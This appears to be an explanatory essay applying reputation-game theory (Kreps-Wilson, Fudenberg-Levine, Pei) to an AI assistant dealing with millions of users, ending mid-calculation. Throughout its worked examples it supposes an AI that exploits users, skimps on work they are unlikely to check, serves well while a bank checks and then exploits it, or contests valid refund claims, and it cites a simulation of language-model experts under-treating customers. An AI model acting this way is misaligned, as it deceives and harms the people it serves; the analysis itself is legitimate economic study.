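# Reputation when one long-lived AI deals with millions of short-lived human counterparts

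## What is a reputation game, and who are its players when an AI serves millions of people?

A reputation game is a model in game theory in which one player meets a long series of opponents who do not know what kind of player they face. The opponents use the player's past actions to predict what it will do next, and act on that prediction. Economists built these models for cases such as a chain store that wants to scare off competitors, or a restaurant that could save money in the kitchen without its diners noticing at once. An AI assistant with millions of users is in roughly the same position, because it stays while its users come and go.

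Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, lists the usual ingredients of a reputation game. A long-run player takes part in every round and cares about its total payoff over time. It faces short-run players, each of whom considers only the present encounter. The only private information is the long-run player's knowledge of whether it chooses strategically or follows a fixed rule. In the AI case, the long-run player is the AI and the short-run players are its users. What "the AI" refers to is less obvious than it sounds, and the last part of this section discusses it.

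### The assistant game

The stage game is the single encounter that the players repeat. In the assistant game, the AI chooses whether to serve or exploit the user, and the user simultaneously chooses whether to rely on the AI or guard against it. Exploiting could mean steering her towards a product that pays a commission, or putting less effort into work she is unlikely to check. A user who relies on the AI acts on its answer as it stands, while one who guards against it checks the answer elsewhere or keeps sensitive details to herself. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the user's second.

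| | User relies | User guards |
|---|---|---|
| AI serves | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| AI exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from a standard example that *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) calls the product-choice game, in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. They set an order of preference and keep the arithmetic easy, but they are not measurements of any real assistant.

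A player's best response is its best action given what it expects the other player to do. If the user relies, the AI gets 3 from exploiting and 2 from serving. If she guards, it gets 1 from exploiting and 0 from serving. So exploiting is the AI's best response whatever the user does. The user's best response depends on p, the probability she gives to being served. Relying gets her 3p on average, and guarding gets her 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so relying is better when p is above one half.

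Together, these give a single encounter one stable outcome. The user can work out that the AI will exploit, so she guards, and each side gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing its action alone. Both would do better with serve/rely, which gives the AI 2 and the user 3, but they cannot reach it in one encounter. The user has to choose before she knows how the AI behaved, and if she relies, the AI gains by exploiting her.

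Repetition changes the AI's calculation if later users find out what it did to earlier ones. The size of the change depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the long-run player puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff n rounds away has weight δⁿ. Theorists multiply the discounted sum by (1 − δ) to make it comparable with the payoff of a single round, so an AI that earns 2 in every round has a total of 2.

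Suppose that users rely on the AI as long as it has always served, and that all later users guard once it exploits anyone. The AI earns 2 per round if it always serves. If it exploits today, it earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. At δ = 0.9 this average is 1.2, so the AI does better by serving. At δ = 0.3 it is 2.4, so the AI exploits. The two options are equal at δ = 0.5.

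In theory, a busy service should be far above that threshold. If it handles a million conversations a day, its owner values income a year away at 80% of income today, and each conversation counts as one round, then δ is within one part in a billion of 1. This overstates the AI's patience, because conversations run in parallel and news spreads slowly. If users take a month to learn about an exploitation, a month is the better unit, and δ is about 0.98. The calculation is an inference from the model with invented inputs, but it shows that when volume is high, even a fairly impatient owner discounts very little from one conversation to the next.

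### Types, priors and the meaning of reputation

Patience alone does not determine the outcome. Mailath notes that in the repeated game with these payoffs, the long-run player can get any average payoff between 1 and 2 in equilibrium once δ reaches one half. In one equilibrium, users rely on the AI until someone gets hurt. In another, the AI always exploits users and they always guard against it, and neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

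Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out another limitation of this version of the game: it looks the same after any history as it did at the start. However many times a firm has worked hard, customers in this theory have no reason to think it more likely to work hard tomorrow. People do say that such a firm has a "reputation", but the word only describes the equilibrium the players happen to be in.

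The remedy is to let users be unsure what they are dealing with. A type is a possible kind of long-run player. The strategic type (also called "normal" or "rational") chooses whatever maximises its discounted payoff. A commitment type follows a fixed rule whatever the incentives, such as "always serve". The prior is the probability users assign to each type before seeing anything. Reputation is the probability they currently assign to the long-run player being a given commitment type. Because reputation is a belief about the AI, a purely strategic AI can have an excellent one.

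Users revise that probability by Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior gives 1% to the type that always serves and 99% to the strategic type, and suppose users expect the strategic type to serve in this round with probability 20%. The overall chance of service is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.208.

That is well under one half, so the first user guards. Now the AI serves her anyway, and the fact enters the public record, the information about the AI's past conduct that new users can see. The probability that it is the committed type becomes

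0.01 / 0.208 ≈ 0.048.

One act of service has raised the AI's reputation from 1% to nearly 5%. If the next user also expects the strategic type to serve a fifth of the time, she puts the chance of service at about 24%. She still guards, but with slightly less conviction than the user before her.

As Wolitzky writes the general rule, the new reputation equals the old one divided by the probability that users had assigned to the good conduct they then saw. The more the conduct surprised them, the more reputation rises. If users had been certain that even the strategic type would serve, the divisor would be 1 and reputation would not change. The committed type never exploits, so a single recorded case of exploitation reduces this reputation to zero, and later good conduct cannot restore it.

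*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves that a sufficiently patient player can be guaranteed nearly the payoff it would get by publicly binding itself to the conduct that suits it best, even if its opponents initially see only a 1% chance that it is bound to that conduct.

### Why a daily user can still be a short-run player

A short-run player in a reputation game always plays a best response to what they expect today. In *Reputation*, Manea (2016) allows this player to be either a series of people who each play once or one very impatient person. The label describes how a person chooses, and life span matters only so far as it affects that. Many people use the same assistant every day for years and care how it will treat them next month, but they can still be short-run players if they choose this way.

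A patient user would depart from that only if doing so benefited her later. For example, she might guard on a day when she expects good service, to punish the AI for something it did last week. She then gets 2 instead of the 3 she would have got by relying, and the AI loses her reliance in one conversation out of many millions. If the AI's conduct responds to users in the aggregate, her protest changes nothing she will ever notice, so she may as well rely.

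Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996), in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*, make this argument exact. Their model has one large player and a continuum of small ones, all long-lived. It assumes anonymity, meaning that a change in one small player's conduct doesn't affect the public history. In a repeated game, each small player then plays a short-run best response in every period, however much she cares about the future. This limits the possible equilibria because, as Maskin, Kreps and Fudenberg observe in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, nothing can induce players who are unconcerned about the future to give up their immediate best responses. Scattered users will rely on the AI when they expect service and guard against it when they expect exploitation, and the AI can't count on them for any other reward or punishment.

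In the same paper, Celentani and Pesendorfer also study games in which today's choice has lasting effects, such as a household deciding whether to invest in capital that a government may later tax. The household is too small to influence the government, and it will invest only if it expects taxes to stay low for long enough to recover the cost. One year of low taxes is not enough to persuade it. By analogy, a person who moves ten years of business records into an AI assistant needs to trust its conduct for much longer than someone who asks it one question, but she is no more able to affect that conduct than anyone else.

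Anonymity is also a strong assumption for a product with user accounts. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) drops it and lets the large player observe each small player separately. Small players still become negligible as their number grows if the large player sees their actions with some noise and the number of actions it controls stays bounded. A government that sets one tax rate for everyone meets the second condition. An assistant that remembers each user and adapts to her may not, because its possible actions multiply with every new account. This is an inference from the theorem, not yet an established result about AI. If it is right, some users' own behaviour does affect their relationship with the AI, and their private histories (the records of their own dealings with it, which other users do not see) matter.

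*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) studies cooperation in large communities and compares how fast players discount the future with how much information monitoring can provide about each of them. When there is little information relative to the discounting, every equilibrium payoff is consistent with nearly myopic players. Size alone therefore does not make people short-sighted, and a large population can behave quite differently if each person is monitored closely. The result applies only loosely to AI users, because the paper models a community rather than an audience facing one dominant player.

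The short-run label fails in two situations. The first is when the customer is large. A ministry or a bank that brings in a tenth of a developer's revenue can threaten to leave, and the developer has reason to take the threat seriously. The theory suggests that good conduct may be less effective at winning over such a customer than a casual user, even though the large customer has more experience to go on. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived player may suspect its opponent of behaving well only until it lets its guard down. A bank, for example, may fear that the AI will serve it well while employees check the work, then exploit it once they have been dismissed. A record of good service can't rule this out, because the bank was still checking when the AI built that record. A casual user has no later rounds to protect, so she relies on the AI if she expects good service today.

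The other is the organised public. Users who are negligible one by one can become a large player if something lets them act together. The standard historical case is the medieval merchant guild. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated-game model to argue that guilds emerged because they allowed the rulers of trading centres to commit themselves to the safety of foreign merchants. Without a guild, a ruler who robbed one trader lost only that trader's business, whereas a guild could withdraw the business of all its members. Other economic historians dispute the account, partly because many trading centres held several rival guilds, which made a joint boycott unlikely. The logic still holds, and it sets a fairly demanding test for a users' association or consumer body today, which has to get people to guard against the AI together, including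 those whom the AI has treated well.

### What the long-run player is

The long-lived player is "the AI", but that term could refer to at least three things, and the theory applies differently to each. What follows is inference from the definitions above, except where a named study reports a finding.

The most familiar candidate for the player is the developer, a company with a commercial aim that carries out its choice through training. The model's conduct is then the company's action, as a restaurant's cooking is its owner's. The company's logs, complaints and press cuttings provide the memory that the theory needs, and its brand provides continuity because it outlives any one model version. The company's patience depends on its finances. A firm that expects to dominate its market for decades has a discount factor δ near 1, while a firm with six months of cash has a lower one. The weakness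 of this reading is that a company may intend one kind of conduct and train another.

That reading depends heavily on the brand. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it business and who can, at any time, take what clients have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. The agent is deterred by the loss of the future business its old reputation would have attracted and by the cost of starting again. If a new identity is cheap and a credible record is quick to rebuild, both deterrents weaken and reputation may fail to discipline anyone. The paper's main application is AI agents that trade on blockchains, where an agent can often drop one identity and create another at little cost. Reputation is much more likely to discipline a developer with a household name than an unnamed operator of such agents, even if the two run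 identical software.

A second candidate is the training process, which does not require anyone to plan. Training reinforces whatever conduct earns more reward across many conversations, and over time the resulting model may behave as though it had weighed the consequences. Memory here means the data that reach the training process, and continuity means that feedback on one version helps to shape the next. Patience depends entirely on how long a period the reward covers. If the reward consists of ratings that users give at the end of each conversation, the effective δ between conversations is close to zero, because a trick that pleases people today and drives them away later does not lower the reward. If it includes whether users are still there a year later, training favours conduct that a patient player would choose. Either way, the reward is a proxy for the payoffs in the table and may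 not match them well.

On the most demanding reading, the player is the AI system itself, with lasting goals of its own. It needs a way to carry information between conversations, or goals stable enough that separate copies pursue the same end without communicating. Those goals must also survive retraining, or the system must care about what its successors achieve. It must also be willing to give up something now for the sake of later rounds. A system could have one of these properties without the others, and the theorems about patient players would then not apply to it.

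One simulation suggests that whether language models respond to reputation depends on the objective experimenters give them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports on markets in which language models play experts who know more than their customers about what treatment a problem needs. When the experts had no particular objective, removing the reputation mechanism raised the rate at which they intended to under-treat serious problems by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, an effect that faded over the rounds. The rise was 0.07 for experts told to care about overall efficiency. For self-interested experts it was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple use of the theory, in which reputation affects behavior because players are self-interested. The experiment covers simulated markets and objectives supplied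 by researchers, so it provides little evidence about goals that a system might hold on its own account.

A single chat session is not a long-run player under any of the three readings. By default, a session starts without knowledge of other conversations and ends when the user closes the window, so it gains nothing if the next user decides to rely. Memory features, later training and the developer's interest in its own reputation can connect one session to the next. Without them, a session that maximised its own payoff would be a short-run player too. If it met a short-run user, it would exploit, she would guard, and each would get 1, as in the single encounter.

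## How can a small chance that the AI is committed decide the outcome?

The theory of reputation grew out of the economist Reinhard Selten's 1978 puzzle about a chain of shops. A monopolist has a branch in each of many towns, and in each town one potential competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can fight it with a price war or acquiesce and share the market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in a general form, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1.

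| | Monopolist's payoff | Competitor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | a | 0 |
| Competitor enters, monopolist acquiesces | 0 | b |
| Competitor enters, monopolist fights | −1 | b − 1 |

The monopolist earns most when competitors stay out. Once a competitor has entered, a price war costs the monopolist 1 unit, while sharing the market causes no further loss.

Selten showed that the monopolist cannot keep competitors out by fighting the first few entrants if everyone understands the game completely, even though most people would advise it to fight. In the last town, the monopolist has no later competitors to deter, so it acquiesces, and the last competitor therefore enters. In the second-last town, a price war cannot change what will happen in the last one, so the monopolist acquiesces again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier town, so every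 competitor enters and the monopolist earns nothing anywhere.

Wolitzky asks what the 101st competitor should do if the chain has 1,000 towns and has fought the first 100 entrants. By backward induction, the competitor should enter and expect no resistance, even though that prediction has failed 100 times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the difficulty to common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Selten's game, it is common knowledge that the monopolist does better by sharing than by fighting. Competitors who see a price war therefore can't explain it, and they don't change their expectations.

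### How a small doubt keeps competitors out

Both 1982 papers solve the puzzle by making competitors slightly unsure what kind of monopolist they face. Kreps and Wilson suppose that the monopolist may be "strong", which means it gains from a fight in the short run, perhaps because it enjoys fighting. A "weak" monopolist has the payoffs in the table. Milgrom and Roberts keep those payoffs but suppose that competitors see a small chance that the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. The two models give much the same results.

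Suppose that, despite this doubt, a weak monopolist still acquiesced to every competitor, as in Selten's solution. Then a single price war would prove that the monopolist was strong, and all later competitors would stay out. A weak monopolist would therefore choose to fight, since it would lose 1 in that town and gain *a* in every remaining one. So Selten's solution is no longer an equilibrium.

In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson found, a competitor with n towns left, counting its own, stays out if the probability that the monopolist is strong exceeds bⁿ. Suppose b is 1/2 and that probability starts at one in a thousand. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1024, every competitor with ten or more towns left stays out. If the chain has 1,000 towns and a is 2, then 991 competitors stay out and a weak monopolist expects to earn 991 × 2 = 1,982, compared with 0 if competitors were certain it was weak.

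The last few towns go differently. Kreps and Wilson trace them for b = 1/2 and a prior of one in ten. The fourth-last competitor stays out, because 1/10 is more than 1/16, but the third-last enters, because 1/10 is less than 1/8. A weak monopolist then fights with probability 1/3, which puts the overall chance of a fight at

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4.

If the monopolist fights, its reputation for strength rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The next competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a. Since the monopolist earns a when a competitor stays out, its expected gain is 1, which just offsets the loss from the price war. If it acquiesces, everyone knows it is weak and both remaining competitors enter. The length of this endgame depends on b and the prior, so adding towns to the chain does not lengthen it.

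The monopolist also needs some patience. Kreps and Wilson calculate that a weak monopolist acquiesces to the first entrant if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is one third when a is 2.

Milgrom and Roberts mention a possible case from ocean shipping, where government studies in the early twentieth century reported that established lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They say it is hard to know whether the lines meant to deter future entrants.

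An AI's reputation for service works by the same mechanism as a chain store's reputation, though it helps the people who respond to it and the chain store's harms them. Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which both sides move at once and one of the monopolist's actions is worse for it whatever the competitor does, as serving is for the AI in the assistant game. Even in that version, a slight doubt about the monopolist's type is enough to make it choose that action in all but the last rounds.

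### The theorem and its proof

The chain store results depend on which unusual type competitors think the monopolist might be. Wolitzky observes that a small chance that the monopolist always accommodates entry has no effect. He also describes a 1986 result by Fudenberg and Maskin that, in games between long-run players, a theorist can choose an unusual type to support almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot outcome. A convincing theory should therefore not depend on a type chosen to produce the desired result.

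In 1989, Levine and Fudenberg got around this problem by looking for the lowest payoff the long-run player could get in equilibrium, rather than working out everything the players do.

Their theorem refers to the Stackelberg action, the single action to which the long-run player would most like to bind itself in public. In the assistant game, an AI bound to serve would face users who rely, and it would earn 2. An AI bound to exploit would face users who guard, and it would earn 1. Serving is therefore the Stackelberg action and 2 is the Stackelberg payoff. (A rule that mixes serving and exploiting could earn more, but the 1989 theorem covers only fixed actions.)

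The theorem applies when both sides move at once and each short-run player sees all earlier play. Suppose the type that always takes the Stackelberg action has a positive prior probability, however small. Then for any ε > 0, a sufficiently patient strategic player earns at least the Stackelberg payoff minus ε in every Nash equilibrium.

The full proof for the assistant game is short. Take any equilibrium, and suppose that the AI serves in every round. Let μ be its reputation at the start of a round, and let p be the probability the user assigns to being served. Once the AI has served her and this is recorded, its reputation becomes μ/p by Bayes' rule. Because p is at most 1, the AI's reputation cannot fall as long as it keeps serving.

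Now pick a number q just above one half. A user who puts p at q or higher will certainly rely. She can guard only in a doubting round, one in which p is below q, and in any such round the AI's reputation grows by a factor of more than 1/q, which is almost 2. But reputation is a probability, so it cannot grow past 1. If it starts at μ₀ and there are K doubting rounds, then μ₀/qᴷ is at most 1, and this rearranges to

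K ≤ log μ₀ / log q.

If the prior is 1% and q is just above one half, the right-hand side is about 6.6, so there are at most six doubting rounds no matter how long the game lasts.

It remains to count payoffs. The AI gets at least 0 in a doubting round and 2 in all the others. The worst timing puts every doubting round at the start, because early rounds have the most weight. An AI that always serves therefore earns at least

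2δᴷ.

The strategic AI can behave this way, so in equilibrium its actual strategy must earn it at least as much as doing so would. This holds in every equilibrium because the argument doesn't depend on the details of any particular one.

At δ = 0.99 and a prior of 1%, the guarantee is 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88. With a prior of one in a million, there can be up to 19 doubting rounds, and the guarantee is about 1.65. The second prior is ten thousand times smaller but allows only 13 more doubting rounds. Each doubting round roughly doubles the AI's reputation, so the maximum number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks.

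In the slowest case, users put the chance of service at about one half in every round. Each act of service then roughly doubles the AI's reputation, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. At 64% the next user has to rely, even if she is sure that a strategic AI would exploit her, because the chance that the AI is committed is well above one half. More pessimistic users start to rely sooner, because service surprises them more. If they expect a strategic AI to serve only a fifth of the time, as in the earlier example, the first three acts of service raise its reputation to about 5%, 20% and 56%, and users then start to rely.

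### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets a lower bound on the AI's payoff, but it does not guarantee that the AI will serve everyone. The bound does not include the user's payoff of 3 from serve/rely. Wolitzky points out that the long-run player need not take the Stackelberg action all the time in equilibrium. The theorem allows a strategic AI to serve for a while and then exploit someone if that gives it a higher payoff.

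Users need not end up believing that the AI is committed. Suppose they expect even a strategic AI to serve for now, because it has a good name to protect. The AI's reputation then stays at 1% while this continues, but users still rely on it. They learn from its record of service to expect more service, though they may never learn why it serves.

The prior can include other types. Some users may suspect that the AI always exploits, or that it serves for a hundred rounds and then stops. These other types don't affect the proof, which uses only the probability of the type that always serves. Wolitzky adds that the players need not be in equilibrium, as long as users choose their best response to some strategy they attribute to a strategic AI, and the AI chooses its best response to what those users do.

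For any fixed level of patience δ, the guarantee shrinks to zero as the prior approaches zero. At δ = 0.9 and a prior of one in a million, it is only 0.27, which is useless to an AI that can always get 1 by exploiting. But the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the prior, so a modest increase in patience offsets a large drop in the prior.

### From many possible outcomes to one

The theorem is striking because repeated games usually have a very wide range of equilibria. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, almost any payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others can hold them to. Maskin and colleagues proved a version for games that mix long-run and short-run players, where fewer outcomes are possible in equilibrium, but still many.

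Suppose, for example, that everyone in the assistant game watches a daily public lottery. On 30% of days, users expect service and rely. On the other days, they expect exploitation and guard. If the AI ever exploits on a service day, all later users guard. If the AI serves on every service day, it earns 2 on those days and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.3, and at δ = 0.99 it has no reason to break the pattern. Changing the percentage produces any other average between 1 and 2, and nothing in the game favours one percentage over another.

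Now suppose users believe there is a 1% chance that the AI is committed to always serving. On a day when they expect exploitation, the AI can serve instead. A strategic AI following the pattern would never do that, so users conclude that this one is committed, and all later users rely on it. The AI gives up 1 today and gains 2 in every later round. This rules out both the lottery equilibrium and the bleaker one in which the AI always exploits and users always guard.

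More patience therefore allows more equilibrium outcomes when users are certain of the AI's type, but fewer when they think it might be committed, because it raises the lowest payoff the AI can get in equilibrium. At δ = 0.99 and a prior of 1% that the AI is committed, no equilibrium gives the AI a payoff below 1.88.

Milgrom and Roberts find that if the number of potential entrants is infinite, there is an equilibrium with credible price wars even when everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs, but there are also many other equilibria. Repetition alone therefore makes a reputation for toughness possible, while a small doubt about the monopolist's payoffs makes it hard to avoid.

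### What counts as a round when millions use the AI at once

The theorem assumes that each user sees everything that happened earlier before she chooses. An AI's conversations run in parallel, so a round should be the interval between updates of the public record. This definition is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, and the bounds below use invented inputs.

In a remark that supports this reading, Kreps and Wilson split each town's contest into many smaller ones with proportionally smaller stakes. They found that the number of occasions the monopolist has left to show its toughness decides the outcome. A conversation gives an AI such an occasion only if later users hear about it before they decide whether to rely on the AI.

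The number of users who may guard against the AI before it earns a good reputation depends on how long a round is. Suppose users initially see a 1% chance that the AI is committed. If each conversation were a round, at most six users would guard. If a round is a month, everyone who uses the AI over half a year may guard. The table below gives the guaranteed payoff, again for an owner who values income a year away at 80% of income today.

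| Public record updates | δ per round | Guarantee, prior 1% | Guarantee, prior one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.9994 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Monthly | 0.98 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Quarterly | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| Yearly | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

The AI can always get 1 by exploiting, so a guarantee below 1 adds nothing. With daily updates, it hardly matters whether users start with a prior of 1% or one in a million. With quarterly updates, whether the guarantee is useful depends on the prior, and with yearly updates it is useless in both columns. The owner values the future the same way in all four rows, which differ only in how quickly news reaches users.

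A month of conversations also contains more evidence than one conversation, though how much more depends on what users think a strategic AI would do. If they think it sets a single policy for the month, a million good conversations amount to one observation. If they think it decides afresh each time and serves about half of its users, a month in which it served everyone almost proves commitment. The limit of six doubting rounds holds in both cases, because the chance that everyone is served is never higher than the chance that one particular user is. But the limit requires a record that would show any exploitation, even of a single user, and real records are rarely that complete.

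### Is anyone really committed?

One objection is that committed types do not exist, because any developer that serves its users today would stop if the gain were large enough. If users know this, they should assign a prior probability of zero to the type that always serves. The theorem then does not apply, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

Pei (2019), in *Trust and Betrayals*, makes a more careful version of this complaint. He argues that in practice everyone faces some temptation to break their word, including the role models others want to imitate, and that economists mostly treat committed types as a modelling shortcut. Many different fixed rules lead to the same payoff, and a fixed rule does not respond when the long-run player's circumstances change, so we can learn little from these models about how a trustworthy player would behave.

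Part of the answer is that the theorem requires users to believe the AI might be committed, and they can believe this even if no committed AI has ever existed. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that deterrence can survive even when every competitor knows the monopolist is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. By analogy, a user who is privately certain that a developer would exploit her if doing so were profitable might still expect good service this month, because she thinks other users are undecided and the developer wants to win them over.

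A committed type doesn't have to be irrational, either. The strong monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model has different payoffs from the weak one and acts on them. The AI equivalent would be a developer that loses by exploiting people even in a single encounter. For example, it might sell subscriptions and take no commissions, so that steering a user towards a bad product earns it nothing. Users can reasonably give some weight to that possibility without assuming that developers are unusually virtuous.

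AI systems can also be committed in a more literal sense. A deployed language model computes its replies from its weights, the numbers set by training, which stay the same until the developer changes them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a learning agent can treat its opponents as part of a stable environment if their policies are frozen, but not if they are learning too. A model with frozen weights is stable in this sense. It does not reconsider between conversations whether exploitation would now benefit it more. If training has given it a firm disposition to serve, it will keep serving even when it would gain more by exploiting, so it behaves like a commitment type for as long as that version is in use.

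This last step is an inference with weak points. Frozen weights fix a policy, but the policy may be bad. It might serve everyone well except people who seem unlikely to check, and freezing the weights would preserve that too. The developer can also replace the model, so if the developer is the real long-run player, a set of weights binds it only until the next release. If users update their beliefs monthly, starting from a 1% prior that the AI is committed, a version that lasts six months could, in the worst case, be replaced before users stop guarding against it.

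### Reputation without committed types

Pei removes commitment from the model entirely. In his trust game, a buyer first decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer does not, both get 0. If the buyer does, the seller chooses between high effort, which gives the seller 1 − θ and the buyer B, and low effort, which gives the seller 1 and the buyer −C. Here θ is what the seller gives up by choosing high effort. It lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every seller is tempted to betray a buyer who trusts it. Sellers differ only in θ, which never changes. Each seller knows its own θ, but buyers have to infer it from the seller's record.

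Buyers trust the seller if they put the probability of high effort above a cutoff, γ = C/(B + C). If they knew θ exactly, even a very patient seller could earn no more than 1 − θ. Uncertainty raises this limit. When the seller is patient, Pei shows, the highest equilibrium payoff for a seller with cost θ is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. The first factor is what the seller would earn if it could bind itself publicly to work just often enough to be worth trusting. The second is a reduction that depends on the most trustworthy seller that buyers can imagine.

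Suppose that B and C are equal, so that γ is one half, and that the seller's cost θ is either 0.1 or 0.5. A seller with a cost of 0.5 could earn at most 0.5 if buyers knew its cost. When they are unsure, it can earn about 0.71, close to the 0.75 it could earn by committing publicly. A seller with a cost of 0.1 can earn 0.9 in either case, because there is no lower-cost seller for it to imitate. If the lower cost were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the seller with a cost of 0.5 could earn about 0.746.

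The formula does not include the prior probability of the low-cost seller, so buyers only have to consider such a seller possible. A smaller prior makes a reputation slower to build, but the delay matters little to a patient seller. In Pei's result, much as in the 1989 theorem, a slight possibility of a better-than-typical seller has a large effect on what the typical seller can earn. For the AI case, this suggests that it may be enough for users to consider it possible that the developer has unusually small temptations, rather than none at all.

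With costs of 0.1 and 0.5, the formula gives the high-cost seller a payoff of 0.71, which it reaches by winning the buyer's trust in about 95% of rounds and then choosing low effort in half of those rounds. Since a buyer's gain from high effort equals the loss from low effort, buyers who deal with this seller break even on average. They still trust it because they cannot tell which seller they are facing, and the chance of high effort looks good enough each time. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the seller's reputation improves after high effort and gets worse after low effort, so it can choose low effort for a while and then rebuild its reputation with high effort.

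Pei acknowledges that, without committed types, his formula gives the best payoff a patient seller can reach but does not exclude equilibria in which the seller does much worse. Committed types do exclude those equilibria when both sides move at once, as in the assistant game, so the objection still partly holds. If users allow only for AIs with different temptations, a patient AI can get a good reputation but is not guaranteed one.

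Even committed types cannot provide the guarantee in the trust game, because the buyer moves first. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when the two sides do not move at the same time, since different strategies may then look the same to an observer. If nobody ever trusts the seller, one that would have worked hard leaves the same record as one that would have cheated. The assistant game avoids this problem by assuming that the AI serves or exploits even a user who guards, and that later users find out which it did. That is realistic for a user who asks the AI a question and checks the answer elsewhere, but not for one who guards by never opening the app, because the AI then has no chance to show how it would have treated her.

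## Is the most profitable reputation a cooperative one?

The 1989 theorem guarantees a patient AI nearly its Stackelberg payoff, but whether users benefit depends on the stage game. Mailath and Samuelson note that, against short-run players, a type that follows a more complicated rule doesn't guarantee a higher payoff than one that does the same thing in every round. We can therefore find the AI's most profitable reputation by looking at a single encounter.

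### Four games

Suppose an AI can put its most important warning at the top or the bottom of a long answer, and a busy user reads only one of the two. Both get 2 if she finds the warning at the top, 1 if she finds it at the bottom, and 0 if she misses it. This is a common-interest game, because whatever is better for one side is better for the other. If the AI were committed to the top, users would read the top, so that is its Stackelberg action. Reputation still matters, because both sides could get stuck at the bottom, where neither gains by switching alone. A small chance that the AI always writes at the top rules this out in the long run. Since the two payoffs are always equal, the long-run payoff guaranteed to the AI is also guaranteed to its users taken together.

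In the assistant game, the Stackelberg action is to serve, which gives the AI 2 and the user 3.

In the chain store game, the most profitable reputation is for fighting. With a = 2 and b = 1/2, a monopolist known to fight keeps the competitor out and earns 2, while the competitor gets 0. In a single encounter, the monopolist would share the market and earn 0, and the competitor would get 1/2. An AI handling refund claims for an airline could be in the same position as the monopolist. A passenger decides whether to file a claim, and the AI decides whether to pay or contest it. If contesting costs both sides more than paying would, as a price war does, the payoffs have the same form. The airline's most profitable reputation is then for contesting every claim, even valid ones, because passengers stop filing.

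In the fourth game, the AI and a user split 10 units by each demanding 3, 5 or 7 at the same time. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. A user who is certain that the AI will demand 7 does best by asking for 3. If the AI were committed to 5, she would ask for 5, and if it were committed to 3, she would ask for 7. The AI therefore does best by committing to 7, although an even split is also an equilibrium when the game is played once.

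| Game | Stackelberg action | Payoffs under it (AI, other side) | A stable outcome of one encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at top or bottom | Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Assistant game | Serve | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Chain store | Fight | 2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Demand game | Demand 7 | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The AI gains from its reputation in every row. Compared with the last column, the other side gains in the warning and assistant games and loses in the other two.

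A reputation for hard bargaining is also easier to keep than one for service. The AI could earn 3 instead of 2 by exploiting a user who expects service and relies on it, but it would only lose by demanding less than 7 from a user who expects a demand of 7 and asks for 3. A reputation for hard bargaining is also quick to build. A user who puts the chance of a demand of 7 above 4/7 will ask for 3, so with a prior of 1%, users ask for more in at most eight rounds, by the counting argument behind the 1989 theorem.

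The guarantee depends on which types the other side considers possible, as in the chain store game. If users think the bargaining AI might always demand 5 but don't consider that it might always demand 7, the theorem guarantees the AI only about 5.

Toughness has a further advantage when the AI faces a patient counterpart, such as the bank that fears good service will end once its employees stop checking. The 1989 theorem fails against such a counterpart, even if the AI is much more patient than the bank. Wolitzky describes an exception that Schmidt found in 1993. The much more patient player can still secure the payoff from an action that already gives the other side the worst outcome it can be forced to accept, because a change in behavior could not make the other side worse off. Demanding 7 meets this condition because the AI could not push the bank below 3 whatever it did. Fighting also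 meets it, but serving does not, because the AI could later switch to exploiting. A tough reputation may therefore work on a large customer when a reputation for service would not.

But the large customer may also be building a reputation. If both sides insist on 7, both get nothing until one gives way. Wolitzky suggests that play in games with this kind of conflict will resemble a war of attrition.

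### Serving just often enough

So far, each commitment has been to a single action. The AI can do better in the assistant game by committing to a mixed one, in which it serves with a fixed probability p and exploits otherwise, choosing at random in each encounter. A user relies if p is above one half. The AI then earns

2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p,

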